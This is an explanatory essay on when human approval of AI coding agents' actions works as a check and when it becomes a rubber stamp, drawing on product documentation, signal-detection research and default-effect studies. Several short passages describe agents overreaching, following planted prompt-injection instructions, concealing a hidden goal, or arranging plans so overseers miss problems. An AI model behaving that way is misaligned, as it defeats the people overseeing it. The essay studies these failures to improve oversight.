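# Clicking Next and clicking Approve: when human approval of AI agent actions works as a check and when it becomes a rubber stamp

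## How an AI agent asks a person for permission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send messages. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show a permission prompt, a message that asks a person to allow or refuse the action. Requiring a person's approval for each consequential action is called per-action approval. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asking before each command protects users but also makes them click "approve" often, and over time they stop looking closely at what they approve.

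The way agents ask for permission is clearest in coding agents, because their makers document it in detail. Leading examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot.

### From a request to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a surrounding program that gives it a list of tools and carries out the tool calls it writes. A tool call is structured text that names one of these tools and supplies its inputs. For example, a call might name the tool that runs typed commands and supply the command `npm test`. The program runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call, or a final answer if the task is done.

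After the model writes a tool call, the program checks the call against a set of rules, then runs it, refuses it, or shows it to a person and waits for a decision. This check applies even if the model ignores its instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions to the model influence what it attempts, but only the program's rules determine what can run.

Suppose a programmer starts Claude Code in Manual mode, where a person reviews actions, and types, "Check that the tests pass, then clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while others are on a server the whole team uses.

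1. The model calls for a look at the project's files. No prompt appears. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that only read, and it runs them without asking.
2. The model calls for `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. A box appears with the title "Bash command" (Bash is the program that interprets typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer picks Yes, the tests run, and the model receives the results.
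3. The model lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names fit a pattern, and writes a command that deletes them. A box appears with the same title, a short description, the command and the same question.

A needless test run wastes a few seconds, while the deletion may destroy a colleague's work. The programmer sees the same form both times, and only the wording of the command and its description differs. The third step is almost identical to a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user had asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the local ones.

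### The answers on offer

Permission prompts usually let the person choose some version of allow once, allow always or refuse. The prompt for `npm test` has four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to automated review; and no.

"Don't ask again" approves much more than a plain yes. Claude Code saves the answer as a rule in the project's settings, and the rule applies in future sessions anywhere in that project. A programmer who picks this option for `npm test` has therefore also approved next month's test runs, whatever the test files contain by then. Permission to edit files is an exception and lapses when the session ends. Claude Code offers "Don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow.

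If the programmer refuses permission and gives a reason, the model receives the reason and continues with a different approach. In the main conversation, refusing without a reason stops the agent's turn.

### Five arrangements

Every permission system has to determine what the agent can touch and when it must ask, according to *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides. A sandbox limits what the agent can touch by putting a boundary, typically enforced by the operating system, around the files and network addresses its commands can reach. There are five main arrangements for when the agent must ask, and most products let users combine them.

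Per-action approval never covers every action, because somebody has to decide in advance which actions count as consequential. In Claude Code's Manual mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for sensitive work, only reads run without a prompt. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands freely inside the project folder, and it asks when it needs to edit files outside that folder or use the network. These choices greatly affect how often the agent interrupts a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. That is about one prompt for every fourteen actions,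 though the ratio varies with the task and the configuration.

Under plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the agent's whole plan before it starts. Claude Code's version lets the model read files and run exploratory commands, but normally blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the written plan. The user can also edit the plan or send the agent back to keep planning. To approve the plan, the user chooses either to approve each edit individually or to leave the rest of the session to automated review.

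A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a whole class of actions. Answering "don't ask again" creates one, and users or their employers can also write them by hand. Claude Code applies rules that refuse actions first, then rules that require it to ask, then rules that allow actions. A rule that refuses every command beginning with `aws` (Amazon's cloud tools) therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that the user has allowed.

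In automated review, a second model judges proposed actions in place of the person. When in doubt, it blocks the action or passes it to the person. Products differ in which actions they send to this reviewer. Codex sends only the requests that would otherwise go to the person, so work inside the sandbox continues without an extra check.

The last arrangement is to run the agent without checks. Claude Code's flag for this is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, though rules that refuse an action still apply. Codex has a similar setting with the alias `--yolo`. Anthropic recommends using its flag only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, where the agent can do little damage. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks skipped.

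### Which products still ask by default

Until the summer of 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode by default. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode, its name for automated review, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those three subscriptions. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code on every plan and cloud provider, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

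Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, and users who had already chosen a default keep it. Scripted runs with no person at the keyboard also start in Manual mode, but in those runs Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program supplies it. Auto mode still asks the person when a user-written rule requires it, and Claude Code goes back to asking after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

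OpenAI has kept the person as the default reviewer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a guide to Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app, recommended "Ask for approval" as the starting point for most tasks. Desktop users had to enable automated review in the settings before it appeared in the menu. GitHub offers partly automated review as an option. On October 26, 2026, it made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot, alongside a manual mode and an allow-all mode (GitHub, 2026). If the user selects assisted permissions, a model lets through the requests it classifies as clearly safe and leaves the rest to the user.

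Of the three products, only Claude Code has stopped asking about routine actions by default. Permission prompts are becoming less standard for supervising coding agents, but Anthropic still advises Claude Code users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why an action may be bad

Anthropic's engineering article distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

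The agent may overreach by taking an action beyond what the user asked for or authorized. The branch deletion is an example if the programmer had only local branches in mind. Anthropic considers such behavior tricky to catch because the agent is pursuing the user's goal and its reasoning isn't hostile.

The agent may misjudge what an action will affect. For instance, it may delete a branch that it assumes is its own but that belongs to someone else. The user may well have authorized the agent to delete its own branches, but the agent is wrong about who owns this one.

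An attacker can plant instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent may follow them instead of doing the user's task. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Finally, the agent may pursue a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each new model for it.

A refusal stops the action in all four cases, so the reviewer does not need to diagnose the cause, but does need a reason to refuse. Recognizing overreach requires knowing what the user meant, which the user knows best. Recognizing a misjudged effect requires knowing who owns the branch, which the user may know no better than the agent does. Planted instructions can produce a command plainly unrelated to the task, which an attentive person has a fair chance of noticing. A hidden goal is the hardest to catch this way because a model that conceals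 its intent may submit a request that looks benign, as Trębacz and colleagues point out. Per-action approval is therefore best suited to catching overreach, provided that the person reads the prompt.

### What an approval is for

An approval may do three jobs. One is to catch bad actions, and another is to give the user's authorization. Deleting a shared branch, for example, is good or bad depending on whether someone entitled to decide wants it gone, and a yes can settle that. Anthropic applies this idea in the instructions for its automated reviewer, which is told to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under the same instructions, consent to one action does not automatically extend to a similar one later.

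An approval can also record who is responsible. Codex can log every decision about a tool call, including whether the call was approved and whether the decision came from the user or a configuration file. The log is off by default, and companies turn it on for audits and compliance.

One click can do some of these jobs and fail at others. If the programmer presses Yes on the branch deletion without reading it, the approval has not checked the action, yet a log would still show that the user approved. An approval step is a rubber stamp when the person's answer barely depends on whether the action is good or bad. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which might mean that they rarely read them or that nearly all the actions are harmless, and the approval rate alone is not enough to tell which. The important questions are when a person who has clicked Approve many times before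 will still refuse a bad action, and what users gain and lose when a plan, a rule or a second model decides instead.

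## What makes an approval a rubber stamp

An approval step discriminates if reviewers are more likely to reject a bad action than a good one. The less it discriminates, the more it is a rubber stamp.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly calls human oversight meaningful if it improves the system's decisions, rather than being a formality or a "symbolic gesture". Discrimination, the ability to tell actions that should be approved from those that should not, is the part of that improvement visible in the reviewer's answers.

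### Approval rates and catch rates

Three numbers describe a reviewer's situation. The catch rate is the share of bad actions the reviewer refuses. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of good actions the reviewer refuses. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are bad.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are bad. A careful reviewer refuses 4 of the 5 bad requests and 10 of the 995 good ones, and so approves 98.6% of all requests. An inattentive reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random approves 97%, catches 0.15 bad requests on average, and has an 86% chance of missing all five.

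The careful reviewer therefore has the higher approval rate. The table also includes a jumpy reviewer, who catches the same 4 bad actions but also refuses 300 good ones. The table's last column gives d′, a measure of discrimination explained below.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98.6% | 80% | 1.0% | 3.2 |
| Inattentive, refuses 3% at random | 97.0% | 3% | 3.0% | 0 |
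| Jumpy | 69.6% | 80% | 30.2% | 1.4 |

When bad actions are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats good ones. If the careful reviewer had missed all five bad actions, the approval rate would have risen only from 98.6% to 99.0%, so the 97% figure for Claude Code is consistent with both attentive and inattentive users. A high refusal rate is equally weak evidence of attentiveness, as the jumpy reviewer shows. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about human supervision of AI in general, and recommends that auditors combine correction rates with a close reading of individual cases.

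A third party can infer from the careful reviewer's approval that an action is less likely to be bad. Before review, 1 request in 200 is bad. Among the requests this reviewer approves, 1 in 986 is bad. Among those the inattentive reviewer approves, the rate is still 1 in 200, so that reviewer's approval carries no information about the action.

### Ability and caution

A reviewer can raise the catch rate simply by refusing more of everything, so the catch rate alone doesn't show how well they tell good actions from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, measures this ability separately from the general readiness to refuse. For this reason, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

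The theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it looks. Good actions mostly look safe and bad ones mostly look dangerous, but both kinds vary, and their impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer refuses whatever looks more dangerous than some threshold. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

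d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful refusal rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the area under the curve lies below 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Likewise, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.01) = −2.33. For the careful reviewer, d′ is 0.84 + 2.33, or about 3.2. For the inattentive reviewer, the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0, which means that the reviewer's decisions don't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

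The threshold's position is called the criterion and is calculated as c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful refusal rate)]. A positive c means that the reviewer leans toward approval. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies d′ and c to AI agents that must decide whether to act or hold back. In its results, d′ barely changed between two generations of DeepSeek's models, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was about as good at telling which tasks to decline, but it was more inclined to go ahead.

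The same can happen to a person. Suppose the careful reviewer keeps a d′ of 3.2 but raises the threshold for refusing until they refuse only 1 good action in 10,000. Their catch rate then falls from 80% to about 29%. So a reviewer with a high d′ can still be a rubber stamp. d′ measures how well the reviewer can tell good actions from bad ones, and the gap between the catch rate and the rate of refusing good actions shows how much they use that ability in their answers.

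Rarity seems to push people in this direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. Some conditions had targets in about half the images, others in 30% or fewer, most often 2 to 5%. When targets were rare, people leaned more toward answering that there was none (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate. Looking for a weapon in an X-ray also differs from reading a shell command. Still, the finding suggests that a programmer who can recognize a dangerous command may approve one because such commands are so rare.

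### When reading is worth the time

Careful reading takes time, and most prompts turn out to be harmless. Reading a prompt is worthwhile when

base rate × gain in catch rate × loss > cost of reading.

The gain in catch rate is the share of bad actions caught by careful reading minus the share caught by glancing. The loss is the average damage a bad action does if nobody stops it. Suppose 1 action in 2,000 is bad, careful reading raises the catch rate by 0.7, and reading takes 20 seconds. For reading to be worth the time, the loss must exceed 20 × 2,000 ÷ 0.7 seconds, or about 16 hours of work. If 1 action in 200 is bad, as in the earlier example, the threshold is about 1.6 hours.

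Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used this kind of reasoning to defend computer users who ignore security advice. He considered an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. That averages 0.98 seconds per user per day. Advice that takes longer than that each day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every attack. Herley concluded that users who reject such advice are acting rationally, and he thought the security community needed educating more than the users did.

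His argument applies only partly to permission prompts, because prompts differ and a reviewer can see some of the differences at a glance. A programmer might reasonably guess that a request to run the project's tests is almost never harmful, while 1 in 50 requests to delete branches on a shared server is a mistake. At that rate, even a 24-minute loss is enough to justify 20 seconds of reading. A sensible skimmer approves the test runs at once and stops to read the deletion request, while a negligent reviewer skims past both. Both have a high approval rate and a short average reading time, even though only the sensible skimmer separates risky requests from safe ones.

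The loss in the formula is an average, and a few disasters can account for most of it. If 99 out of 100 bad actions waste a few minutes each and the other wastes 2,000 hours, the average loss is more than 20 hours, and reading before approving is worthwhile even if only 1 action in 2,000 is bad. A programmer relying on personal experience will probably have seen only the minor losses.

For some actions, reading the approval prompt has no value, however little effort it takes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for AI agents that can spend resources to verify a stored memory before acting on it. Verification is wasted when the stakes are so low that the agent should act even if the memory fails the check, or so high that it should abstain even if the memory passes. Human attention is likewise useful only when what the prompt displays could change the person's decision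 to allow or refuse the action.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the trade-off to calculate what share of actions to review. In its model, errors do more harm when they spread through later unreviewed actions. The best policy is to review roughly a fifth of actions if the expected harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, 92% if the harm is four fifths of that cost, and all actions if the harm exceeds it. The exact shares depend on an assumed rate of spreading. The formula also treats a reviewed action as harmless, so it holds only for a reviewer who catches every error, and not for a rubber stamp, which incurs the full cost of review without reducing the harm.

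### Who pays for a missed error

The person who spends the 20 seconds reading is often not the person who suffers the loss. Suppose a team would lose 40 hours to a bad action, including 10 hours lost by the programmer who approved it. If 1 action in 2,000 is bad, reading is worthwhile for the team, whose loss is above the 16-hour threshold, but not for the programmer. Herley found the same split in online fraud, where banks at the time covered nearly all of their customers' losses.

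*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who hand tasks to an AI and choose how much effort to put into checking its output. A worker checks when the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the value of a correction to the worker, exceeds the effort of checking. This is the formula above with the worker's own stakes. In the paper's main illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as its own burden. Some checks the institution would want are therefore not worth the effort to the worker, even one who is neither lazy nor biased.

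In Huang and colleagues' model, workers switch abruptly between checking and not checking, so a slight difference in their ability to spot errors can end the checks altogether. A more reliable AI can also leave the institution worse off, because some workers respond by delegating more and checking less. These results are mathematical, and the numbers in the illustration are assumptions, so they show that rational neglect is possible but not how common it is.

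Losses may also fall outside the firm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that buy both AI capacity and verification. Verification discourages AI agents from chasing a proxy score at the expense of useful work. When firms share a common risk, society gains if each moves a little spending from capacity to verification, though owners in this model do not always buy too little verification.

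Whether skipping a prompt counts as neglect therefore depends on whose losses the reviewer is supposed to weigh. A programmer with access to a shared server can't decide this privately, the way one working alone on a throwaway project can. An employer who wants prompts read more carefully has to make them easier to read or give the programmer a reason to care about the team's losses.

### Cases that test the definition

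Some reviewers read every word and still cannot tell a good action from a bad one. By the definition, their approval is a rubber stamp. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. "Rubber stamp" is therefore best understood as describing the approval step, not the reviewer's diligence. This matters when choosing a remedy, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training as reasons overseers fail to detect problems, and urging people to concentrate helps with only some of these.

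If an agent never errs, a reviewer who always approves its requests never approves a bad action, and the catch rate is undefined because there was nothing to catch. The definition of a rubber stamp therefore has to depend on what the reviewer would do if a bad action came along. If the reviewer would approve it, the step is a rubber stamp, though a harmless one as long as the agent remains perfect. But a clean record can't establish that the agent is perfect. After 1,000 harmless actions in a row, a base rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, assuming independent actions with the same risk). At that rate, 20 seconds of reading per action would be worthwhile if a bad action caused a loss of more than roughly 2.6 hours. The record may also look clean because the reviewer failed to notice harm afterward.

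An approval step might also prevent errors by deterring them. Economists have long studied inspections that deter misreporting, and the hidden tests in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* work this way, by giving the agent less reason to write code that only appears to succeed. Deterrence lowers the base rate of errors but doesn't show up in the catch rate, so detecting it requires comparing what agents propose with and without a reviewer. It also requires the agent to at least believe that the reviewer can tell good actions from bad ones. An agent that had learned in training that reviewers always approve would not be deterred. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a worse possibility, in which an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect arranges its plans, explanations or timing so that problems go unnoticed.

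A reviewer's ability to tell good actions from bad ones is also useless if the answer has no effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an approval step may record a click that could never have changed the action. Its test traces a proposed action from start to finish to check whether the reviewer gets the necessary evidence, whether a refusal blocks every route to the same result, and whether a modified action needs a new approval. The author's own approval queue, built to reserve certain decisions for people, failed this test.

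### Measuring discrimination with planted actions

Ordinary logs rarely show how often reviewers catch bad actions, because such actions are scarce and nobody labels the ones that get approved. A tester can measure this directly by occasionally replacing the text of an approval prompt with a dangerous command, recording the reviewer's answer, and making sure the command never runs. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and regard a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgment.

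For years, airports have tested screeners with software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real baggage. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who find too few. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. But 51 of those screeners also rated a sample of 600 such images, and they judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may score well without being good at finding weapons.

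Realistic tests will be at least as hard to build for permission prompts. A command that wipes a disk is easy to plant, but anyone who reads it can see that it is dangerous. Overreach is harder to plant, because the same branch deletion may be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. Tests that use obviously dangerous commands are therefore likely to overstate how well people catch overreach, the kind of error they are best placed to judge.

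A catch rate also needs to be read alongside a wrongful refusal rate. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions and reports that 13.6% of the testers refused it, but not how often they refused harmless prompts. Their d′ would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless prompts, and zero if they refused 13.6%. Either way, they approved most of the dangerous commands, which matters more to anyone relying on them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates d′ for people who receive advice from an AI, based on how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. It counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, since agreement in other cases isn't evidence that the advice influenced them.

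Small samples can also make these measures misleading. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted actions might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. Perfect scores make d′ infinite or undefined, so Caruso and colleagues use a common fix that replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind it. With 5 bad actions and 995 good ones, this fix would give someone who approved everything a catch rate of 10%, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05%, and a d′ of 2.0, which is a fairly good reviewer's score. Testers can avoid this by planting more bad actions and comparing them with a similar number of harmless ones.

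Planting bad commands also changes what it measures, because it makes bad actions more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of displays. Students detected more Ts in 250 of these ordinary displays, without a noticeable rise in false alarms, when 50 extra displays containing a T were mixed in and students were told afterward where the T was. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection improved mostly for the target that appeared more often in the extra displays. Planted commands could therefore make programmers more alert to similar commands but little more alert to other dangers. They also may not be the best use of a second look. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test images did not improve sensitivity over having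 two people screen each case.

These tests also take a lot of resources. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts them with checklists, which cover items such as whether the overseer has had training and has a stop button. Checklists take few resources but cannot establish that anyone detects errors. Experiments can, but they require expertise, may not carry over to other settings, and may need repeating when the system or staff change. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Once a score has consequences, people may work to raise it rather than to catch bad actions.

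### Why response time is a weaker sign

Response times are much easier to collect, since a program can log how long each prompt stays on the screen. They can sometimes show that a person didn't read a command, because nobody can evaluate a long, unfamiliar one in half a second. But a quick approval of a familiar test run may be sound, and someone who takes a long time may have been away from the screen or may have read the command without understanding it.

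Search experiments suggest that fast responses can accompany missed targets, but that slower responses don't necessarily mean a more thorough search. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people answer "absent" faster and find fewer of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts a series of attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, in which forcing slower responses did not help. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, the planted targets lengthened "absent" responses from 2.8 to 3.0 seconds. However, eye tracking in a later experiment showed that planted targets directed people's gaze toward items that resembled the targets, without leading them to inspect more items.

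Changes over time are more informative than a single response. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. These patterns can also have innocent explanations, such as growing familiarity with the project. A planted action can help show which explanation is right.

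## Software wizards and the pull of default options

A wizard is an interface that leads a user through a task, such as installing a program or adding a printer, one page at a time. The pages usually have preselected answers and a Next button. Long before AI agents showed permission prompts, critics complained that users went through wizards without thinking about what they were accepting. Psychologists and security researchers have since measured how much people's choices change when one answer is preselected, highlighted or listed first. Their results help explain why a person might press Approve without reading, but a permission prompt differs from a wizard page in ways that make a careless click more dangerous.

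### How a wizard works

Microsoft's *Wizards*, a design guide for Windows 7, divides a wizard into pages with different purposes. On a choice page, the user answers questions. On a commit page, the user starts an action that clicking Back or Cancel cannot undo. A progress page shows the progress of a long operation. In the Windows wizard for adding a printer, for example, the user picks a type of printer, clicks Next, and waits while the wizard searches for available printers.

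Each question can have a default, the answer that takes effect if the user clicks Next without changing anything. *Guidelines for Designing Wizards*, an older set of Microsoft recommendations, told designers to supply defaults for all controls where possible. It also let them put a Finish button on the first page if the defaults were reasonable, so a user could accept every answer in the wizard after seeing only that page.

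Microsoft (2001) traces its wizards to September 1991, when it released Publisher, a program for laying out newsletters and brochures. Until then, "wizard" had commonly meant a technical expert. *Antedatings of computing "wizard"* (Hugo, 2013) quotes Ed Ringness, who led Publisher's original development, explaining that many people lacked the skill to make a page look good and wouldn't have known what the tools were for, however easy they were to use. So the wizard did much of the design first, using templates by professional designers, and the user then changed the result with the ordinary tools. A reviewer for Compute! (1992) made a birthday card this way in about five minutes, and suggested that readers who cared only about the final result warm up their coffee while the wizard worked.

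People use AI agents for much the same reason, to get skilled work done that they can't or would rather not do themselves. But a Publisher user who couldn't have designed a newsletter could still look at the finished page and judge whether it was any good. That is harder with a wizard that installs a program or connects a computer to a network, because the user often can't tell from the result which settings the wizard used.

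Wizards are popular for good reasons. Scanlon's *When to Develop a Wizard* reports on usability tests from the Windows 95 period and finds that wizards help when a goal has many steps, when the steps must follow a fixed order, or when users don't know the subject. Before installation wizards, people had to copy files and edit the computer's startup files by hand, and Scanlon's team had yet to meet a user who would go back to that.

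### Why users click Next

The software designer Alan Cooper criticized wizards in *About Face*, a textbook on interaction design (third edition, 2007). He argued that when every option has a default, people learn to press Next on every page "without critically analyzing why". In his view, such a wizard treats the user as a machine that only sets the pace. He also thought that wizards gave programmers an excuse not to simplify complicated features or explain the ideas behind them.

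Cooper argues that a single page with a sensible default does no harm, but that after many such pages, a user may click Next out of habit on the one page where the default is wrong. This is a designer's judgment, not an experimental result, but Scanlon's tests give it some support. One Windows 95 wizard let people customize how the computer searched its help pages. No user her team saw ever changed its defaults, and many resented the extra click. Users also tended to skip explanatory text, and every attempt her team saw to teach a concept inside a wizard failed. Scanlon saw this pattern repeatedly but gives no counts, so her article doesn't show how common it was.

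By the time of Windows 7, Microsoft had come to a similar view. It had previously recommended many simple pages over a few complicated ones, but its later guide describes making pages so simple that users "mindlessly click Next" as a common flaw, and warns designers not to mistake rapid clicking for good design. A run of "Next, Next, Next, Next, Finish" suggests that the defaults were well chosen, but also that the wizard was unnecessary, since all the choices were optional. Microsoft advises that a page requiring no thought probably doesn't belong in the wizard.

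According to the same guide, Next should only mean moving on without commitment, and clicking Back should undo whatever the last Next did. A button for an action that Back can't undo should name the action, with a verb such as Print or Connect. Microsoft's reason is that users are far more likely to read a button's label than other text on the page, so someone who skips the explanation may still notice that the button now reads Print.

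Clicking Next without reading is often sensible, by the earlier formula for when reading is worth the time. Suppose a default is wrong for 1 user in 50, careful reading raises the chance of noticing by 0.7, and correcting the setting later takes five minutes. Reading the page then saves about 4 seconds on average, less time than most pages take to read. If the page instead determines which disk to erase, and a wrong answer destroys 40 hours of work, reading saves more than half an hour on average at the same error rate, but Cooper's habitual clicker still clicks Next without reading.

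### Installers that exploited the habit

Some companies made money from users' habit of clicking Next by bundling other firms' software into their installers. Raymond Chen's *Dark Pattern* (2018) describes a media player whose installer had a page of "valuable offers" from partner companies, each with a checkbox. The offers at the top of the list were unticked, so users who saw only those had good reason to click Next. The remaining offers, visible only after scrolling, were all ticked, and clicking Next accepted them.

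This trick also caught attentive users. A user who looked at every visible box, found them all empty and clicked Next had checked the page reasonably. But some of the hidden boxes were ticked, and the only clue was a scroll bar at the side.

A default saves the user effort, but it is a good answer only if the person who chose it knows what the user wants and has no reason to choose something else. The media player's maker had such a reason. An AI agent's maker usually has much less to gain from a bad command, but an attacker who plants instructions in a file or web page can get the agent to propose one. Claude Code partly guards against the installer's trick by withholding "Don't ask again" when the prompt can't display the whole rule.

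### The default effect

The default effect is people's tendency to end up with the option that applies if they do nothing or just confirm it. Columbia Business School gives the examples of clicking "next" during a quick software installation and paying for car-rental insurance that the company adds unless the customer declines it.

In a 2003 article in *Science*, the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein proposed three reasons people tend to keep default options. Accepting the default saves people the effort of filling out forms and making an unpleasant decision. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, people compare the alternatives with the default. Because a loss usually feels larger than an equal gain, they give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

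Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were donors only if they signed up. For another group, residents were donors unless they opted out, and a third group had to choose without a default. *In the Literature* (2005) recounts that 42% agreed to donate under the opt-in rule, 82% under the opt-out rule and 79% with no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort can't explain much of the difference.

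*In the Literature* calls the sample small, and the question was hypothetical. But if the groups were about equal in size, the difference of 40 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. People who had to choose without a default answered almost the same way as people whose default was donation, which suggests that the "not a donor" default kept many willing people from choosing to donate.

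The article is better known for its comparison of European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting in countries where they had to sign up, compared with 86% to nearly 100% where the law presumed consent. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even eminent researchers have misinterpreted this comparison. He quotes the behavioral scientist Dan Ariely, who described it as showing the percentage of people willing to donate. In countries with presumed consent, however, the figure includes everyone who had not objected, even people who had never considered the question.

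The effect on actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, after adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant infrastructure. Families may object to a donation, and hospitals may lack the means to carry it out. The later review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and stresses investment in the health-care system. A default can therefore change the recorded answer far more than the outcome, which companies should consider when they interpret logs of approved agent actions.

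Defaults also affect choices other than organ donation. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If two options are otherwise equally popular, this means that about 63% of people choose an option when it is preselected and 37% choose it when the other option is preselected. That difference of about 26 percentage points is close to the average of 27 percent that Columbia Business School gives in its summary of the work.

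The effect varied widely between studies. Several found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults had a stronger effect when people could see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The average may also be too high if researchers didn't publish experiments that found no effect. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 27-point average to permission prompts, which differ from nearly everything in these studies.

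### Order and emphasis when nothing is preselected

Donor forms and wizard pages have a preselected answer, but a permission prompt requires the person to choose one. Experiments in which people had to answer are therefore a closer comparison.

The largest of these, *On the impact of warning interfaces* (Stavova, Matyas and Just, 2016), was done with the security company ESET and tested 15 versions of one question in an antivirus installer during about 26,000 installations. Users had to decide whether the program should detect "potentially unwanted applications", such as adware and spyware. According to ESET's page, such applications usually need the user's consent before they install, and bundled installers are one way to obtain it. The makers of these applications defend them in court, so ESET avoided the legal risk of preselecting "enable" and had users choose between two buttons, neither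 of them preselected.

The original version listed "disable" first. The researchers varied the order, wording, layout and warning signs, and the installer assigned each user a version at random. The table shows some of the results.

| Version of the question | Share enabling detection |
|---|---|
| Original, "Disable detection" first | 74.5% |
| "Enable detection" first | 89.8% |
| Shorter wording, "Don't detect" first | 72.0% |
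| Shorter wording, "Detect" first | 83.9% |
| Standard warning triangle added | 73.1% |
| Explanation in bullet points | 71.6% |
| Red "Notice" added | 71.1% |

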